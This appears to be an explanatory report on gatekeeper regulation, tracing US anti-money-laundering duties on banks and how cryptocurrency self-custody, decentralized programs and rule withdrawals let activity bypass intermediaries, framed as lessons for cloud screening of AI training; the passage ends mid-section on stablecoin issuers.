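# Regulation through intermediaries after activity moves in-house: lessons from finance for cloud screening of AI training

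## What is regulation through an intermediary, and how did it work with banks?

Regulation through an intermediary means policing an activity by placing legal duties on a company the activity passes through. The intermediary may have to check who its customers are, keep records of what they do, report anything suspicious to the authorities, or turn customers away. Money-laundering law is the most developed example. Banks in almost every country must identify their account holders and report payments that look criminal, and regulators fine banks that don't.

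Regulation through an intermediary works only while the activity keeps passing through that intermediary. Governments have considered giving bank-like duties to cloud providers (companies that rent out computing power they control) to learn who is training the most capable AI models, but the largest developers increasingly train on computers they own or control themselves. Finance has faced the same difficulty for much longer, beginning with banks.

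### Why use a third party at all

A police force cannot watch every payment in a country, but banks can, because they make the payments and have to keep accurate accounts. Banks are also far fewer than their customers, and they have offices and licenses. A bank can decline a transfer without an arrest or a court order, which stops the transfer at least at that bank. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, adds that companies in this position usually gain nothing from the misconduct they could prevent, and that they may have resources, information or authority that a government lacks. The first point is only partly true of banks, because they earn money from a launderer's deposits as they do from anyone else's.

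The standard analysis comes from the American legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, used the term gatekeeper liability for liability on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. The typical cases were lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud. Kraakman set four conditions for imposing such duties, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes:

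1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers deters it.
2. Private incentives to prevent it are missing or inadequate.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers".
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent customers, whose dealings with the gatekeeper become slower and less trusting.

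Most of what follows depends on the third condition. A doorman who keeps a violent drinker out of one bar protects that bar, but changes little else if the drinker can go to a bar next door that has no doorman, or drink at home. The condition therefore concerns the whole market around the gatekeeper, and a gatekeeper can meet it one year and fail it the next even if it does its job just as well.

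Even where all four conditions seem to hold, the policy must still work better than its alternatives. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper duties supplement the direct liability of individuals and firms, and are justified only if the combination deters wrongdoing at lower cost than other regimes would. That is very hard to show, and the figures below suggest that nobody has quite shown it for banks.

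In political science, *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds an intermediary to the usual two-party model of regulator and target, and calls the result the RIT model. An intermediary is any actor that works directly or indirectly with the regulator to affect the target's behavior. It has something the regulator lacks, such as access to the target or specialist knowledge, and it may be more independent or more widely trusted. The RIT model is broader than Kraakman's because it includes auditors and charities that nobody threatens with liability. It also includes a point that Kraakman's conditions leave implicit: a regulator can use an intermediary only if a capable one exists, though it can sometimes create one.

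### Three forms of bypass

Bypass means that the regulated activity continues without passing through the intermediary that carries the duty. It takes three forms.

An activity moves in-house when someone does for themselves what they used to buy from an intermediary. A family that takes its gold out of a bank vault and puts it in a safe at home has moved storage in-house. So has a person who holds the secret keys to their own cryptocurrency, which is called self-custody.

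In a change of provider, the activity moves to a company that the rules do not yet cover, as when people start sending money through a phone app whose operator is not a bank. Lawmakers can extend the duty to the new company because it is still an intermediary, so the damage is mostly the delay before they do.

The third form is direct dealing, in which users deal with each other over a protocol (a shared set of technical rules) that nobody runs. File sharing was an early example. Zittrain describes how newer peer-to-peer software removed the central websites and services that courts could hold responsible and shut down. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, which distributed such software, but Zittrain observes that the ruling had no practical effect on the distribution and use of these programs. He expected regulators to turn next to software writers and press them to build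 in ways to recall or disable software after a user has installed it.

The forms can combine. Someone who keeps their own cryptocurrency keys has moved storage in-house, and if they send coins to a stranger over a public network, they are also dealing directly. The remedy depends on the form. The state can respond to a change of provider by adding the new provider to the list of covered companies. For the other two forms there may be no company to add, although a person or firm that has moved an activity in-house is sometimes large and visible enough for the state to regulate directly.

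### One transfer through a bank

The American rules go back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which required banks to keep records. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) administers the act and recounts its history in the background to a proposed rule of April 2026 (FinCEN, 2026). In 1992 Congress let the Treasury set minimum standards for banks' anti-money-laundering programs, covering internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made the programs mandatory and added formal customer identification, three decades after the record-keeping rule. Internationally, the G7 governments set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. It writes the international standards and assesses whether countries apply them, which is why banks in different legal systems go through similar steps.

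Suppose the owner of a small import firm in Ohio opens a company account and a month later wires $40,000 to a supplier abroad.

The first step, identification, takes place before any money moves. The bank collects and checks the firm's name, address and tax number. It must also identify the beneficial owners, the real people behind the company, whom a 2016 rule defines as anyone who owns a quarter or more of it and one person who controls it. This customer screening, which bankers call know-your-customer (KYC), also covers what the account is for.

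In February 2026 FinCEN excused banks from repeating the ownership check each time an existing customer opens another account. A rule it proposed on November 17 would write that relief into the regulations and specify what information a bank must obtain about each owner, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). Banks had also hoped to check customers' answers against a government database of businesses' true owners, but in August FinCEN permanently exempted US businesses from reporting their owners to it, according to Sanneh's *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (2026). As a result, the Ohio bank now depends more on what the importer tells it about its owners.

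The owner then orders the transfer. If it is for $3,000 or more, the bank keeps details of the sender, the amount and the recipient, and passes identifying details to the next bank in the chain. The bank also files a currency transaction report when a customer brings in more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not anything looks wrong. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that in November 2026 FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old plan to lower the threshold for cross-border transfers and apply the requirement to cryptocurrency.

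Monitoring comes next. Software compares the payment with what the bank expects of a small importer, checking whether $40,000 is a normal order and whether the firm has dealt with this country before. Under section 314(a) of the PATRIOT Act, investigators can also send the names of suspects through FinCEN to financial institutions, which search their accounts. No police force could run that search by itself. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that in fiscal 2025, 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects went to nearly 14,000 institutions and produced 64,259 positive responses.

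If the payment still looks wrong after an employee reviews it, the bank files a suspicious-activity report, usually within 30 days. The bank is not allowed to tell the importer about the report. Five federal agencies confirmed in a joint statement in September 2026 that the bank may still ask what the payment is for and where the money came from, and may even explain that a delay has to do with suspected fraud. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) summarizes the statement.

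Filing the report does not stop the payment, because the bank decides separately whether to refuse it. The bank must block the payment if the supplier is on a sanctions list, but in ordinary cases of suspicion it has wide discretion to let the transfer go through, decline it, or close the account. Kraakman calls an intermediary a whistleblower when it alerts the authorities, a bouncer when it turns away customers who fail a simple test, and a chaperone when it watches and influences a client through a long relationship. Banks play all three roles but act mostly as whistleblowers, and their reports prevent crimes only if somebody acts on them.

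Refusal also causes the harm to innocent customers that Kraakman worried about. A bank can drop a whole category of customers if it finds them too troublesome to check. FinCEN acknowledges this pattern in its April proposal and links it to one-size-fits-all treatment of risk. People who are turned away still need to send money, so over-cautious screening can push business toward other channels.

Banks keep complying because federal banking agencies examine their programs every 12 to 18 months and penalties can be heavy. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, nearly all of it on TD Bank. It is less certain whether this pressure satisfies the "will" in Kraakman's "can and will." In August 2026 FinCEN fined the broker UBS Financial Services $125 million for willful violations, the second such action against the broker, according to Morrison Foerster.

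### How much laundering did the banks stop?

Nobody knows how well regulation through banks has worked. The evidence consists of a few estimates of how much criminal money the authorities seize, set against estimates of how much there is, and both sets of estimates are poor.

*Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (El Khoury, 2026) gives the usual range for illicit finance, 2 to 5 percent of world GDP. El Khoury, a lawyer at the International Monetary Fund, judges that decades of effort have not meaningfully curtailed laundering, because its scale still fits that range while the world economy has grown. That may well be right, but the range is weak evidence for it. It goes back to a 1998 speech by Michel Camdessus, then the Fund's head, who offered it as a likely consensus figure, and it is so wide that laundering could have halved as a share of GDP and stayed within it.

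The best-known official estimate of the share of criminal proceeds that authorities catch is the United Nations' 2011 figure of 0.2 percent, cited by the New Zealand financial news site interest.co.nz. The harshest estimate comes from Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher. In *Uncomfortable truths* (2018), Pol used the proportion of criminal funds that authorities seize or forfeit as an "interim proxy" for effectiveness and found it close to a rounding error in criminals' accounts. In a 2020 paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), Pol wrote that authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, or 0.1 percent, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Pol warns in the paper's abstract, reprinted in Climateer Invest's *Anti-money laundering* (2021), that the data are poorly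 validated.

The finding that authorities recover very little criminal money looks solid, even though every input is uncertain. If the true flow were only $1 trillion, the recovery rate would rise to 0.3 percent, and if seizures were also three times larger, it would reach about 1 percent. But the rate is hard to interpret, because seizure comes at the end of a long process involving police, prosecutors and courts, and a low rate could reflect poor performance by any of them.

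Pol also compared countries, which gets closer to measuring the effect of the rules. Britain had extended money-laundering duties to professions such as lawyers and accountants, and Australia had not. Pol told RNZ (2018), New Zealand's public broadcaster, that the research showed no material difference between such countries in the criminal money they intercepted. Suzanne Snively of the anti-corruption group Transparency International replied that nobody should expect tougher rules to stop criminals outright, and that the changes had at least raised awareness. The comparison is evidence against quick gains from adding more gatekeepers, but it is limited because it again measures success by money seized and the countries differ in many other ways.

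Costs are hardly better known. In its 2024 proposal, FinCEN put the American cost of running programs and filing suspicious-activity reports at $5.1 billion to $7.5 billion a year, and in 2026 it still believed the total might be several billion. It estimates that an average bank or credit union spends about $598,700 a year on its program. FinCEN extrapolated from the methods of two older studies, by the Government Accountability Office and the St. Louis Federal Reserve, and it concedes that public data for a robust estimate are scarce. Its figures are hard to reconcile with Pol's global total of $300 billion. If the United States bore even a tenth of that, its share would be $30 billion, four times the top of FinCEN's range. The two totals cover different kinds of business and perhaps different kinds of cost, but the gap is large enough to make any ratio of costs to recoveries too uncertain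 to rely on heavily.

Suspicious-activity reports can at least be counted, though the published totals disagree. FinCEN lists 4.8 million for fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022, along with 21.5 million currency transaction reports. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), also working from FinCEN figures, gives 4.1 million for the calendar year, of which banks and credit unions filed 2.19 million. The different accounting years are unlikely to explain the whole gap. On either total, banks and credit unions filed about half of the reports or less, and casinos, brokers, money transmitters and others filed the rest.

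Defenders of the system make two replies to the seizure figures. The first is that the reports and records help investigators long before anyone seizes anything. The best figures are in IRS (2026), which reports that the US tax authority's criminal investigators searched bank-secrecy data in 94 percent of their cases in fiscal 2025, and that the main subject had at least one filing on record in almost 89 percent of investigations. Between fiscal 2023 and 2025, 98 percent of cases that used the filings ended in conviction. According to FinCEN, the FBI could link a suspicious-activity or currency report to 47.6 percent of active investigations in its organized-crime drug program and 15.1 percent of those in international terrorism.

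Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. A business owner who handles a lot of cash will have currency reports on file whether or not they commit a crime, so a match does not show that the report helped. The conviction rate comes without a comparison figure for cases in which no filing played a part. In FinCEN's survey of users, 91 percent called the data valuable for detecting and deterring illicit activity, but FinCEN notes low response rates in a footnote. The stronger evidence is that 11.7 percent of the tax investigators' cases began with a filing, because those cases might otherwise never have been opened. Still, across the five FBI programs that FinCEN lists, suspicious-activity reports naming FBI subjects came to about 20,000 in the year, or 0.4 percent of all those that institutions filed. Other agencies use the data too, so the share of reports that help somebody is surely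 higher, but most reports probably go unread.

The second part of the reply is deterrence. A criminal who expects questions at the bank may never bring the money in, and seizure statistics do not capture this effect. This is plausible, and probably the strongest argument for customer screening. But the bank cannot tell whether someone who stayed away gave up the crime or moved the proceeds in cash. Some money always bypassed the banks in this way, so even the figures from before cryptocurrency come from a system that criminals could avoid.

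Banks do far better when they know exactly which payment to stop. Victims of online fraud and their banks reported $362.6 million in stolen funds to FinCEN's Rapid Response Program in fiscal 2025, and partner institutions froze half of it. Banks already have the power to block stolen money, but usually no one tells them which transfers to block.

The US government now largely accepts the complaint about paperwork. In a statement published by FinCEN announcing the April 2026 proposal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had asked institutions to "measure success by the volume of paperwork". The proposed rule would have banks direct more attention to higher-risk customers and less to lower-risk ones. Supervisors would distinguish flaws in a program's design from failures to carry it out, and would act against banks mainly for significant or systemic failures. Banking agencies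 would also have to consult FinCEN before taking major supervisory action. The Federal Reserve did not join the April proposal but proposed matching rules in July.

Orrick, in *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), doubts that the proposal would change much in practice, since the essential structure of banks' obligations would stay the same. American Banker's seminar notice *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) indicates that banks were still preparing for a final rule in September. The proposal might well make banks better at judging their customers, but it would do nothing about money that never reaches a covered institution.

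## What happened to money-laundering rules when people could hold cryptocurrency themselves?

Cryptocurrency let people send large sums across borders without any company handling the payment. Cash had always allowed something similar, but someone had to carry the bulky notes. Governments have spent more than a decade trying to extend money-laundering rules to cryptocurrency. They have had fair success with exchanges, which are companies much like banks, but very little with payments that no company handles.

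### How self-custody works

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin is a set of entries in a public ledger, and thousands of computers around the world keep copies of it. Each entry assigns an amount to an address, a string of letters and numbers. To move coins from an address, a person needs its private key, which is a secret number. Wallet software on their phone or laptop uses the key to sign an instruction and sends it to the network. The other computers check that the signature fits the address and that the coins have not already moved, then add the transfer to the ledger. The recipient can then pass the coins on using their own key. Nobody needs an account to do this, and the ledger contains no names.

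Many owners open an account at an exchange, which holds the keys to their coins and moves the coins when they ask, much as a bank moves deposits. In self-custody, the owner keeps the key, in software or on a piece of paper. Official texts call this arrangement an unhosted wallet.

If the Ohio importer pays the foreign supplier $40,000 from one self-custody wallet to another, none of the bank's checks take place, because the bank's staff or software carried them out. Nobody verifies who owns the firm or asks whether the order is normal for a firm of its size. When investigators send out a suspect's name, no institution has this payment in its files. Nobody can decline the transfer or has a duty to report it. The importer must still obey tax law and may not pay anyone on a sanctions list, but the state now has to rely on the importer's honesty or investigate afterward. Investigators would have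 a permanent public record of the payment, which cash would not have left.

Covered companies may still see both ends of the chain, because the importer probably bought the coins on one exchange and the supplier may want to sell them on another. If the supplier could pay its workers and landlord in cryptocurrency, it would not need the second exchange. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) treats this as a development to watch, particularly for stablecoins (tokens pegged to a currency), and finds too little data to tell how common it has become.

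### Duties that fall only on companies

The same report defines a peer-to-peer transfer as one that involves no crypto service provider (an exchange, custodian or similar business) and no other business with money-laundering duties. By definition, then, the rules miss these transfers. According to FATF's 2021 guidance, this is because its standards generally place duties on intermediaries rather than individuals. In its July update on how countries apply those standards, FATF (2026) calls the absence of anyone responsible for reporting such transfers a "structural gap".

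A government could try to put the duty on individuals, but it would lose the advantages of working through a few licensed companies. A regulator cannot examine the phone of everyone who owns cryptocurrency, and launderers are unlikely to report themselves.

Officials mostly consider direct (peer-to-peer) transfers high-risk, but they have little idea of the total volume. In FATF's survey, 58 of the 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of these transfers called it high, yet only 31 of 133 collect and assess data on the market. FATF had earlier tried to measure the volume but could not give a definitive figure because the data varied too much between companies. The high ratings are therefore based more on what such transfers make possible than on measurements of how people use them.

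### Bringing exchanges under the rules

When customers move to a new kind of provider, regulators usually extend the rules to that provider. They could do this with cryptocurrency exchanges, which hold their customers' keys and carry out their transfers. FinCEN told American exchanges in 2013 that they counted as money transmitters. FATF amended its international standard to cover crypto service providers in October 2018, and adopted a note setting out those providers' duties in June 2019, ten years after Bitcoin began.

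The most demanding of those duties is the Travel Rule, which extends to cryptocurrency the requirement that a bank pass identifying details to the next bank in the chain. A provider must obtain and keep information about the sender and the recipient, and send it immediately and securely to the recipient's provider. Banks put these details in the payment message, but a transfer on a public ledger has no suitable place for them, so crypto companies had to build separate messaging systems. Before sending the details, the sender's exchange must also work out which company, if any, controls the recipient's address.

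The rule also works only if a company at the other end is willing and able to handle the information. An exchange in a country with a Travel Rule law gets little help from an exchange in a country without one. If the recipient holds their own key, there is no second company. The exchange can ask its own customer who the recipient is, but it has nobody to send the data to or to confirm the answer with.

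Most countries that allow crypto businesses have now written the Travel Rule into law. FATF found that 91 of 109 respondents, or 83 percent, had done so by 2026, up from 35 respondents in 2023. That percentage somewhat overstates adoption, because 58 of the 205 jurisdictions in FATF's network did not answer the survey, and those that had not yet decided whether to regulate or prohibit crypto businesses skipped the question. The 91 make up 44 percent of the network, although some of the remaining countries ban crypto businesses.

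Enforcement of the Travel Rule lags well behind legislation. Of the 91 jurisdictions with a Travel Rule law, only 36 reported issuing findings or directives or taking any other supervisory or enforcement action over it. The other 55 make up 60 percent of the total, although FATF's summary describes the share as almost half. Many of the laws are recent, and some supervisors may be working with companies informally before they punish anyone.

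Governments reported these answers themselves, and FATF did not verify them. Some look doubtful. For example, 77 jurisdictions reported inspecting crypto service providers, but only 76 reported having licensed or registered any. FATF's own assessments, which cover the wider standard on cryptocurrency, are less favorable. Of the 149 jurisdictions assessed by April 2026, one complied fully, 51 largely, 64 partly and 33 not at all.

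Some exchanges also operate from abroad, serving customers in countries where they have no license or office. They can charge less because they spend less on compliance. In response, 39 of 114 jurisdictions with licensing rules extend them to certain foreign companies that serve their residents. Switching to one of these exchanges is another change of provider, and regulators have a remedy for it, but the remedy is slow and requires cooperation from abroad.

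The remedy has hardly worked for decentralized finance, or DeFi, programs on a public ledger that let people trade or lend without handing their coins to a company. Someone still controls some of these services, and FATF expects countries to regulate those even when that person is hard to identify. Truly decentralized services fall outside its standards. In the survey, 44 of 142 jurisdictions reported that their measures against money laundering apply to DeFi, but only four require such services to get a license or register, and only two have licensed or registered any.

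### The American attempt to reach the other wallet

In December 2020, FinCEN proposed a rule that would have used exchanges and banks to collect information about people who held their own keys. According to CryptoSlate's *FinCEN CVC/LTDA Transaction Reporting NPRM*, a bank or money transmitter would have had to report to FinCEN when a customer's transfers to or from self-custody wallets totaled more than $10,000 in 24 hours. Above $3,000, it would have had to keep records, verify its customer's identity, and collect the name and physical address of the person at the other end. The rule would have treated accounts at institutions in Burma, Iran and North Korea like self-custody wallets, and would have exempted ordinary transfers between two covered institutions.

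FinCEN modeled the proposed reporting rules on those for cash and the recordkeeping rules on those for wire transfers. It explained its reasons in the proposal, *Requirements for Certain Transactions Involving Convertible Virtual Currency or Digital Assets* (Federal Register, 2020). During 2017 and 2018, FinCEN had observed at least 17 transactions over $10,000 between American financial institutions and self-custody wallets linked to the Lazarus Group, a hacking operation that raises money for North Korea. In each case, a company covered by money-laundering rules was on one side of the transfer and could have asked questions.

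The estimate of scale was weaker. An industry estimate put illicit activity at about 1 percent of the market, or $10 billion, in 2019. FinCEN thought this might be too low, because it had received suspicious-activity reports that year covering $119 billion, or 11.9 percent of the market. But FinCEN conceded in a footnote that a significant majority of the $119 billion related to activity before 2019. It was therefore comparing suspicious activity from several years with one year's market volume, and suspicious-activity reports do not prove that a crime occurred.

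FinCEN allowed 15 days for comments, ending on January 4, 2021. One of its reasons for haste was that delay would encourage people to move unreported assets out of covered institutions and into self-custody or non-compliant exchanges. The rule itself could have encouraged the same movement, because it would have made exchanges more intrusive to use while adding no burden to coins already held outside them. It would also have recorded only the transfer between the covered company and the first private wallet. If the owner of that wallet then paid somebody else directly, no covered company would have recorded that payment.

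Coin Center, a Washington nonprofit that defends cryptocurrency users, had written to FinCEN before the proposal appeared and led much of the opposition. It objected that the proposed rule went further than the rules for cash. A bank that reports a $12,000 cash withdrawal must identify its customer, but doesn't have to ask for the name and home address of whoever the customer pays next. Coin Center also pointed out that some recipients have no name or home address, because a ledger address can belong to a program.

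Troutman Pepper's *FinCEN Officially Withdraws Know-Your-Customer Rule for Non-Custodial Crypto Wallets* includes another industry objection, that compliance would be impossible because self-custody wallets collect no personal information. This overstates the problem. The duty fell on the bank or exchange, which could ask its own customer for the other party's name, and someone paying a known supplier could provide it. Honest customers would have given correct names, but the exchange could not easily check them, so a criminal could have made one up.

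FinCEN reopened the comment period in January 2021 and extended it to the end of March, but never issued a final rule. Reports disagree about when it withdrew the proposal. Unchained's *U.S. Treasury Withdraws Proposed Reporting Requirements for Unhosted Wallets* relied on a Federal Register document of August 16, 2024, Troutman Pepper gave the date as August 19, and CoinDesk's *R.I.P. Unhosted Wallet Rule* (2024) called the withdrawal official later that week. These reports were based on the Treasury's regulatory agenda, a periodic list of rules in progress, which marked the proposal as withdrawn on April 12, 2024. FinCEN did not formally withdraw the rule until October 2026. It announced the withdrawal on October 5 and linked to a notice bound for the Federal Register (FinCEN, 2026), although CoinDesk had remarked in 2024 that the proposal had arguably been dead for years.

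FinCEN cited three reasons for withdrawing the rule: the comments, the administration's deregulatory agenda and a wish for rules that suit digital assets. It did not discuss in its announcement whether the rule would have caught anyone. FinCEN also dropped a proposal on mixers, services that pool many people's coins so that outsiders cannot easily match senders with recipients. *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware* (Pape, 2026) reports both withdrawals.

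The cross-border plan that FinCEN dropped a month later was meant to close a gap in oversight by cutting the American Travel Rule threshold from $3,000 to $250. According to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026), the plan drew nearly 3,000 comments, and some commenters warned that the lower limit would push people who send money home toward services with less oversight.

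### The European compromise

The European Union put a similar but less demanding duty into force. Since December 30, 2024, its regulation on transfers of funds has required crypto service providers to collect information on both parties whenever a customer sends coins to a self-custody wallet or receives them from one. If the transfer exceeds €1,000, the provider must also assess whether the customer owns or controls that wallet. Under guidelines from the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking supervisor, the customer can show this by, for example, signing a message with the wallet's key or sending a small agreed amount from the wallet.

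In March 2022 two committees of the European Parliament voted for a much stricter early draft, which would have made providers verify the person behind any self-custody wallet, including people who were not their customers. Exchanges objected that they had no way to check strangers, and negotiators dropped the requirement that June. The final regulation also exempts transfers between individuals that involve no provider.

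The narrower duty to check that a customer controls a wallet has survived because the customer can prove control in a few minutes, and the provider can refuse the transfer if they don't. The check gives investigators a named person to connect with an address on the public ledger. It doesn't cover the next payment from that address, so the structural gap FATF described remains. The EU required its intermediaries to record more, but did not try to make them responsible for transfers they never see.

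### Sanctions on a program that nobody could stop

The United States tried a more direct approach with Tornado Cash, a mixing program on the Ethereum network. Ethereum's ledger stores programs, called smart contracts, as well as payments. Tornado Cash's developers launched it in 2019 and gave up their power to change or stop its main contracts in 2020. After that, the contracts ran for anyone who sent them coins, without approval from any person or company.

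In August 2022 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control sanctioned Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the program since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group. The $7 billion figure may be too high. Chainalysis, a company that analyzes public ledgers, estimated that the program had received about $7.6 billion in total, so the Treasury seems to have counted nearly all use as laundering.

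Because of the sanctions, GitHub, which hosted the developers' code, took the project down, and the main website for using Tornado Cash went offline. The contracts kept running because no company operated them and nobody could switch them off.

Six users sued the Treasury, with funding from the exchange Coinbase. A federal court in Texas ruled for the government in 2023, but in November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The judges held that the unchangeable contracts were not property, since nobody could own them, control them or keep others from using them. They recognized the danger from North Korean hackers, but left Congress to update a law written before such programs existed. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash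 from the list in March 2025.

The ruling was narrower than some of its supporters suggested, because it concerned one sanctions statute and contracts that nobody could alter. It did not protect contracts that somebody still controls or a company that runs a mixer, and prosecutors could still charge the people behind the software.

In 2023 federal prosecutors in New York charged Roman Storm, a developer of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions and to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The central question was whether Storm had run a business or only published software. FinCEN had made a similar distinction in its 2019 guidance, which treats people as money transmitters if they use anonymizing software to accept and pass on other people's money, but not if they only supply the software. Prosecutors argued that Storm and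 two partners maintained the website most people used, made money from the project, and knew that criminals relied on it. The defense replied that the developers never held users' coins and could not have returned or frozen them.

In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of the unlicensed-business charge but failed to agree on the other two. Later that month a senior Justice Department official announced that the department would not bring new charges of that kind over truly decentralized software whose makers never take custody of users' funds. In May 2024 a Dutch court had convicted another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentenced him to more than five years in prison.

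Prosecutors can charge a developer who falls outside money-laundering supervision, and the threat of prosecution may well discourage others from building similar programs. But prosecution comes after the event and deals with one person at a time. It also does not create the missing intermediary, because a developer who gave up control of a program years earlier still cannot screen its users after being convicted.

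### Tax reporting without a broker

Tax officials faced the same problem. American stockbrokers report their customers' sales to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and in 2021 Congress extended this duty to brokers of digital assets. The change was fairly simple for exchanges, because they already know their customers and carry out their trades. Exchanges and other companies that hold customers' coins began recording sales for these reports in 2025.

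In December 2024 the Treasury and the IRS issued a second rule, for decentralized trading. It put the duty to file tax forms on whoever ran the website or app through which most people reached the trading program, rather than on the program itself. The duty applied only if that operator was in a position to know what the trade was. From 2027 these operators would have had to identify users and report the gross proceeds of their sales.

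This was a cleverer choice of intermediary than in FinCEN's proposal or the Tornado Cash sanctions, because a website usually has an operator whom the government can identify. But users can reach the same program through another website, perhaps abroad, or with software on their own computers. Industry groups sued, arguing that the Treasury had stretched the word "broker" to cover people who never handle a customer's assets, and that these people would have to start collecting personal data they had no other use for.

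Congress repealed the IRS rule before it took effect, so no one learned how much trading would have shifted. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets lawmakers cancel a recent regulation by simple majority. The Senate voted 70 to 28 for repeal, and President Trump signed it on April 10, 2025. The act also bars the IRS from issuing a substantially similar rule without new legislation. The repeal is evidence about the politics of the rule, but not about how enforcement would have worked.

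### Privacy and the CLARITY Act

Many opponents of these rules feared that the required records would expose customers to surveillance and theft, which is a stronger objection than the paperwork. A bank statement shows the bank one account's activity, but anyone who learns who owns a wallet address on a public ledger can see its balance and past payments, and keep watching for new ones. A file linking names and home addresses to wallets would therefore be unusually valuable to thieves, including violent ones, because a victim under threat can hand over the coins on the spot. Exchanges do lose such data, as when Coinbase disclosed in May 2025 that bribed support workers had taken the names, home addresses and other details of tens of thousands of customers.

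Lawful users also have reasons to want a mixer. One plaintiff in the Tornado Cash case had used the mixer to donate anonymously to Ukraine, for fear that Russian hackers would retaliate. People paid in cryptocurrency might not want their employer to see what they spend it on, which an employer could not see if it paid them through an ordinary bank account.

Coin Center and other civil-liberties groups also make a constitutional argument. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) the US Supreme Court held that customers have no Fourth Amendment right to keep the government from their bank records, because they have given the information to the bank. Reporting by intermediaries depends heavily on that reasoning. The groups argue that people who deal directly with each other have told no third party anything, and that the government should need a warrant to find out. On this view, self-custody restores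 a privacy that people had with cash, and calling it a gap in the rules assumes that the state was entitled to the information.

The privacy argument is strong against a duty to identify everyone who holds a key, but weaker against the European rule, which requires people who choose to use an exchange to show that a wallet is theirs. The comparison with cash also has limits, because someone can send $50 million in cryptocurrency across a border in a few seconds, which is impossible with banknotes. But such a rule would most reliably identify people with nothing to hide, and its benefit, which would have to outweigh the loss of privacy, is poorly measured, as the figures on bank reporting and peer-to-peer transfers both suggest.

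Supporters of self-custody have tried to write their position into law through the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (CLARITY Act), a bill that mainly divides oversight of cryptocurrency between two federal regulators. The version that the House of Representatives passed in July 2025, by 294 votes to 134, would also protect individuals' right to hold their own keys and deal directly with each other for lawful purposes. Developers who don't control users' money would not count as money transmitters, which is directly relevant to cases like Storm's.

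The bill then stalled in the Senate, where a procedural vote failed on September 15, 2026. Self-custody remained lawful but without the bill's protection, and developers had to rely on agency guidance and a prosecution policy that a later administration could change. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

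## Where did regulators find other points of control over cryptocurrency?

When people hold their own keys and pay each other directly, no company has a duty to screen the payment, so governments have looked for other ways to identify the people involved or stop the money. They rely mainly on exchanges that convert cryptocurrency to and from ordinary money, stablecoin issuers, and the public ledger. None fully replaces a bank. An exchange knows its customers but handles only what they deposit or withdraw. A stablecoin issuer can stop a payment but seldom knows who is making it, and the ledger records payments but cannot stop them.

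### Cashing out

Few shops accept cryptocurrency, so most holders eventually sell it for ordinary money, usually through an exchange that must check their identity. This check applies even if the coins have passed through many private wallets first.

An exchange can learn a lot at that moment. FATF's March 2026 report on stablecoins describes an Indian exchange that noticed a group of customers who deposited USDT, the largest stablecoin, sold it at once for rupees, and did nothing else with their accounts. Their IP addresses were in Southeast Asia, and several used the same device. India's financial intelligence unit concluded that Indians working in scam centers were sending their wages home. It matched 241 user locations to the area around scam compounds in Cambodia and found compounds it had not known about.

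The check fails when a seller finds a buyer who asks no questions. Many launderers use over-the-counter brokers, who trade privately with their customers and often have no license. In a Canadian case in the same report, a drug network bought cryptocurrency at a regulated exchange, swapped it for stablecoins on trading programs that did not check identities, and moved it through a shell company's wallets. The network then cashed out partly through brokers and partly through regulated exchanges, but investigators still traced the money. Governments can license brokers as they licensed exchanges, but launderers tend to choose brokers in countries that have not done so.

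Holders can also get ordinary money by redeeming stablecoins with the issuer. Issuers typically redeem only for their direct customers, and regulators can attach conditions to redemption. Germany, for example, licensed one issuer of euro tokens on condition that it verify who owns a self-custody wallet before any redemption involving that wallet.

### How an issuer freezes tokens in someone else's wallet

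Bitcoin has no issuer who could cancel it. Most stablecoins are issued by a company that creates tokens in return for ordinary money and promises to redeem them. Tether issues USDT and Circle issues USDC. In October 2025, stablecoins backed by ordinary currency made up 95 percent of the stablecoin market by value.

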